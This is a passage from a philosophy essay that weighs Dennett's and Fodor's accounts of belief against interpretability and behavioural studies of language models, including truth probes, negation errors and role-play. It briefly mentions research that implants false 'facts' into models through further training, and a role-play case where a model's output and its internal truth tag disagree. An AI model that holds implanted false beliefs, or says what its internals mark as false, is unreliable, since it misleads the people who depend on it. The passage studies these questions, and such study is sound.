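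The condition about use is the hardest to assess. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cites experiments by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction. This is good evidence that the direction affects answers, but it doesn't show that models normally depend on it, because pushing hard on almost any part of a model will change its output in some way.

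None of the four conditions requires the representation to have parts, so a model could meet them all without a language of thought. A model could also represent sentences with recurring parts but have no tag for truth. A model with both recurring parts and a truth tag would be fairly close to what Fodor described, with structured content and a mark that gives that content the role of a belief. But these experiments test a model on sentences it is reading at that moment. That limit wouldn't bother Fodor, because his core cases were thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process. The experiments provide much less evidence about the thousands of things a model could be said to believe while it is reading about something else.

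### Is the pattern in the language or in the head?

Some of the same questions came up in a 2026 exchange about grammar in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In the main article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) apply Dennett's argument to concepts such as "grammatical subject". They think the process by which a language model matches a verb to its subject is probably messy and may correspond only loosely to anything in a grammar book. But someone who described that process without mentioning subjects would be like Martians who can predict every movement of a person walking to a café but don't know that the person wants coffee.

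They cite an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues that shows why the concept is useful. The researchers trained networks on text in which every verb came right next to its subject. Two rules fitted this text equally well, because a verb could agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. The researchers then tested the networks on a kind of sentence absent from the training text, comparing "the key to the cabinets is on the table" with "the key to the cabinets are on the table". The networks chose "is". Of the two patterns, only the one we describe with the word "subject" was projectible, meaning that it also held for the new sentences.

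Futrell and Mahowald think uncovering the mechanisms behind a compressible pattern is perhaps the grand challenge of cognitive science, so they don't want linguists to find the pattern and "declare victory". They imagine finding a single neuron that is positive exactly when one word stands in a certain grammatical relation to another. That would show that the relation is useful for processing English and that a network can learn it without having it built in. Finding no such neuron would show much less, because the researchers might have used the wrong method, models might manage without the relation while people need it, or perhaps nobody needs it. For the same reasons, a failed search for inner sentences in a language model wouldn't refute Fodor.

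In a commentary on the article, the philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether these patterns are in the sentences people produce or in the minds that produce them. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition care mainly about minds. Nefdt and Ladyman also say that the comparison with the Game of Life is backwards. In Life, complicated behaviour emerges from simple, exact rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald have a tidy grammar emerging from messier processes. If language were really like Life, formal grammar would be the underlying physics rather than a pattern that emerges from something else.

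Futrell and Mahowald answer that belief is a better comparison than Life. They borrow Dennett's example of the belief that the moon isn't made of cheese, which most people hold without having thought about it. They say that probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a belief, yet the concept explains a great deal.

They could have defended the comparison with Life as well. Dennett's chess-playing machine has a simple rule at the bottom, an arrangement of cells too complex for anyone to take in, and simple chess moves on top. A neural network is similar. Its basic operations are little more than multiplying, adding and replacing negative numbers with zero. The complexity is in its billions of weights, and the simple pattern appears at a higher level. Nefdt and Ladyman compare grammar with Life's rule, but grammar has more in common with the chess moves.

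Their question about location is harder to answer. Futrell and Mahowald say that linguistic theory describes important aspects of observable behaviour and is real on those terms, which seems to place the pattern in what people say and write. We still learn nothing from this about whether a speaker's mind contains grammatical rules.

Raphaël Millière, in another commentary, thinks the idea of a real pattern is too broad for this purpose, since a great many stable statistical regularities qualify. A grammar is traditionally a hypothesis about an algorithm, specifying which structures a speaker builds and in what steps, as well as which sentences are acceptable. Millière would therefore treat algorithms as a special class of real patterns, to be confirmed by interchange interventions. He also asks for simple translations and correct predictions in unfamiliar cases, so that not just any algorithm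 will fit.

Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for these experiments but expect less tidy results, because a model's computations are spread over many parts and many of those computations may be approximate. They point out that brains are no tidier, so anyone who thinks linguistic competence requires a circuit that carries out a rule exactly won't find that competence in people either.

Millière's proposal suits Fodor, whose theory was also about the steps by which one thought leads to another. The reply suits Dennett up to a point, but experiments can measure how accurate an approximate algorithm is. If swapping activations gave the predicted answer 95 per cent of the time in unfamiliar sentences, it would be odd to say that the algorithm existed only in the linguist's interpretation.

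### Inside first or outside first?

Other philosophers disagree about where to begin. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from the inside. They take five conditions from existing theories of mental representation, two of them from Fodor's, and argue that language models meet all five:

- Their internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states help to cause what the model does.
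- Reasoning with them follows the patterns familiar from folk psychology.
- The relations among them mirror the relations among the things they represent, as with representations of colours and directions.
- A selective process, in this case training, gave them their ability to carry information.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that language models have beliefs and desires. Nearly every theory of those states also requires stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence for such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive. So even philosophers impressed by a model's internals still look to its behaviour before they say it has beliefs.

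Chalmers has proposed a programme called propositional interpretability, which aims to interpret AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. Its central challenge is to build a "thought logger" that would take a full description of a system's workings, and perhaps of its surroundings, and produce a running list of what the system believes, wants and so on. A thought logger resembles the syntactoscope that Dennett imagined for reading symbols in a brain, but it wouldn't need to find a separate symbol for each item on its list. Chalmers treats identifying the mechanism behind each attitude as optional. Dennett could accept a list without the mechanisms, but testing Fodor's theory would require identifying them. Even the basic list could never be complete if it had to include the belief that the moon isn't made of cheese and every belief like it, and Chalmers asks only for as many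 attitudes as possible.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should start with a model's behaviour. They point out that a probe trained to recognise true statements might instead be detecting statements that experts widely believe, since the two overlap almost completely in most datasets.

They also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman described. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance affects what people do and has to be fairly consistent, so it could pass many of the tests for belief. To tell the two apart, we have to watch what happens as circumstances change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change, while acceptance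 depends on the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study how models behave across many settings, with probes and similar tools in a supporting role.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran an experiment of roughly this kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: judging from a patient's medical details whether the patient had chronic kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 different questions. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet.

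They then supposed that the model had a single degree of belief, z, about each case, and that its chance of taking an action depended on z through a simple formula:

log odds of acting = a + b × log odds of z

The numbers a and b could differ between questions but not between cases. The formula has to be simple, because with a complicated enough one we could encode all 16 answers in the digits of z. That would be like using the table to interpret a brick wall as playing chess.

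For the most capable models, a value of z worked out from some of the answers predicted the others well. It correctly ranked pairs of cases with different outcomes about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable. So in these tasks, one number captures most of the information in 16 answers, which makes the model's belief a real pattern in its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder established this without examining any activations.

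The results also bear on acceptance, although the study wasn't designed to test it. Some questions changed the stakes. For example, if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the model should order the test whenever the probability of disease is above a third. A single z had to work for every set of stakes, and it did, even when the stakes were described in ways the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. If the models had merely accepted that patients were ill or well, we would expect their apparent confidence to shift with the stakes.

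This supports Friedman and Duede's approach. But their objections to probes apply only to the datasets. Researchers could also change the stakes while recording a model's activations, and see whether the tag for truth stays in the same place.

### Could Fodor's symbols be patterns too?

Being a pattern in activations does not stop a feature from being a real symbol of the kind Fodor wanted. Symbols in ordinary computers are patterns of voltages, and engineers ignore small differences between one high voltage and another, just as Jones ignored the wrong dots in bar code. Nobody concludes from this that computers don't really store numbers. If the brain contains Fodor's symbols, they are presumably noisy patterns in the activity of neurons.

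This gives Fodor an answer to anyone who dismisses inner symbols as mere patterns, but he can no longer say that his symbols are real in a stronger sense than Dennett's beliefs. The pattern in what people do and the pattern in their brains would have to pass the same tests.

The dispute would remain even if Dennett was right about behaviour and Fodor was right about the brain, because they also disagreed about whether the pattern in behaviour depends on the one in the brain.

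Researchers can test this for particular beliefs in language models. Suppose they worked out z from a model's answers about a patient, as Smolin and Wilder did, and used a probe to measure how strongly the model's activations tagged "this patient has kidney disease" as true. They could then change the tag and ask the model all 16 questions again.

| What happens when they change the tag | What it would suggest |
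|---|---|
| All 16 answers shift together, as if z had changed | One inner state explains why the answers agree, as Fodor would expect |
| A few answers shift and the rest depend on other parts of the network | The belief is like the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early, with no single state behind it |
| No answers shift, although the tag had matched z perfectly | The tag carries the information but the model doesn't use it |

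In all three cases z would still predict the answers before anyone interfered, so Dennett could still say that the model has the belief. That is a strength of his view if we only want to know whether the belief is real, but it doesn't explain why the 16 answers agree. The three outcomes would explain the agreement quite differently, and would also lead us to expect different results from further training. If one state produces all the answers, correcting a mistake in one place should correct it everywhere, whereas with many states the other answers might stay wrong.

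Even the first outcome wouldn't prove everything Fodor said. The state might have no parts, and a result about kidney disease might not hold for the belief that Paris is in France. It seems quite likely that some beliefs have a single underlying state and others don't, in which case neither Dennett nor Fodor was right about belief in general.

### When the inside and the outside disagree

The two patterns don't always match. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested six families of language models on statements about cities and countries, including negated ones. Two of the base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, showed a mismatch on the negated statements. Probes trained on the models' activations classified every one correctly as true or false, while the models' own answers were much less accurate.

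The study measures the answers with d′, the gap between the average scores for true and false statements, divided by how much the scores vary. The OLMo 2 base model had a d′ of 0.80 and the Apertus base model had −0.88. If the scores follow a bell curve, OLMo 2 would rate a true negated statement above a false one about 71 per cent of the time, and Apertus only about 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Further training fixed the problem in both models.

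The probes don't quite show that Apertus knew that Paris isn't in Japan when it said the opposite. A negated statement is true when the city and country in it don't belong together. A probe trained on such statements could read off whether Paris and Japan belong together and reverse the answer, so the probe might be supplying the "not". The study's own results suggest this. A probe trained on simple affirmative statements separated the negated ones the wrong way round in both models, so the models' main direction for truth apparently ignored the negation. The study suggests that the models' answers followed this direction too, but didn't check this statement by statement.

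If that is correct, the disagreement mostly disappears, because the inner state recorded that Paris and Japan don't belong together, not whether the whole sentence was true. The model then answered as if the "not" weren't there. Someone who watched only the behaviour could reach the same conclusion by asking Apertus a few simple questions about where Paris is. As with the Othello network, part of the puzzle came from the label the researchers had given the state.

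Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains why wrong answers can still be evidence of a representation. On his account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions, which he considers sufficient but perhaps not necessary:

- It carries information about the thing.
- The system is able to use that information.
- Using it makes the system's behaviour reliable when conditions vary a little.
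- The state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

A system can use a representation reliably but unsuccessfully. A visitor who holds a map of Toronto upside down will get lost in a consistent way, and Yetman thinks it would be absurd to deny that they have a map. Apertus's reversed answers look more like this case than OLMo 2's answers, which were right more often but followed the inner state only weakly. If a model's answers were random, we would have no reason to think it was using a map.

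Dennett and Fodor would probably agree about what Apertus believed. Before the further training, neither would say that it believed the true negated statements, because its answers suggested the opposite and nothing inside it played the role of such a belief. Afterwards, both could say that it believed them. Fodor's sort of account adds a claim about what had changed. The model may already have had the facts about cities and learned only to take account of "not", or it may have learned the facts again in a new form. Its answers to negated statements would be the same in either case.

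Cases in which the mismatch lasts are harder. Suppose a model is playing a character who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. Everything it writes fits the character, but a probe consistently shows that its activations tag the character's claims as false. The probe alone can't establish that the model believes the claims are false and is only acting. It would help to know what the model does when the scene ends, or when the character needs to calculate the date of an eclipse. If the tag predicts what the model does in these situations and the character's opinions don't, the tag is the better guide to what the model believes. If the tag predicts nothing except the probe's output, we should ignore it. And if each predicts about half of what the model does and neither ever becomes the better predictor, there may be no fact about which is the model's real belief, just as Dennett said of Brown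 and Jones.

Researchers have already found something between these outcomes. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues gave models new "facts" through further training and then measured how deeply the models believed them. Many of the implanted facts behaved much like the models' ordinary knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle.
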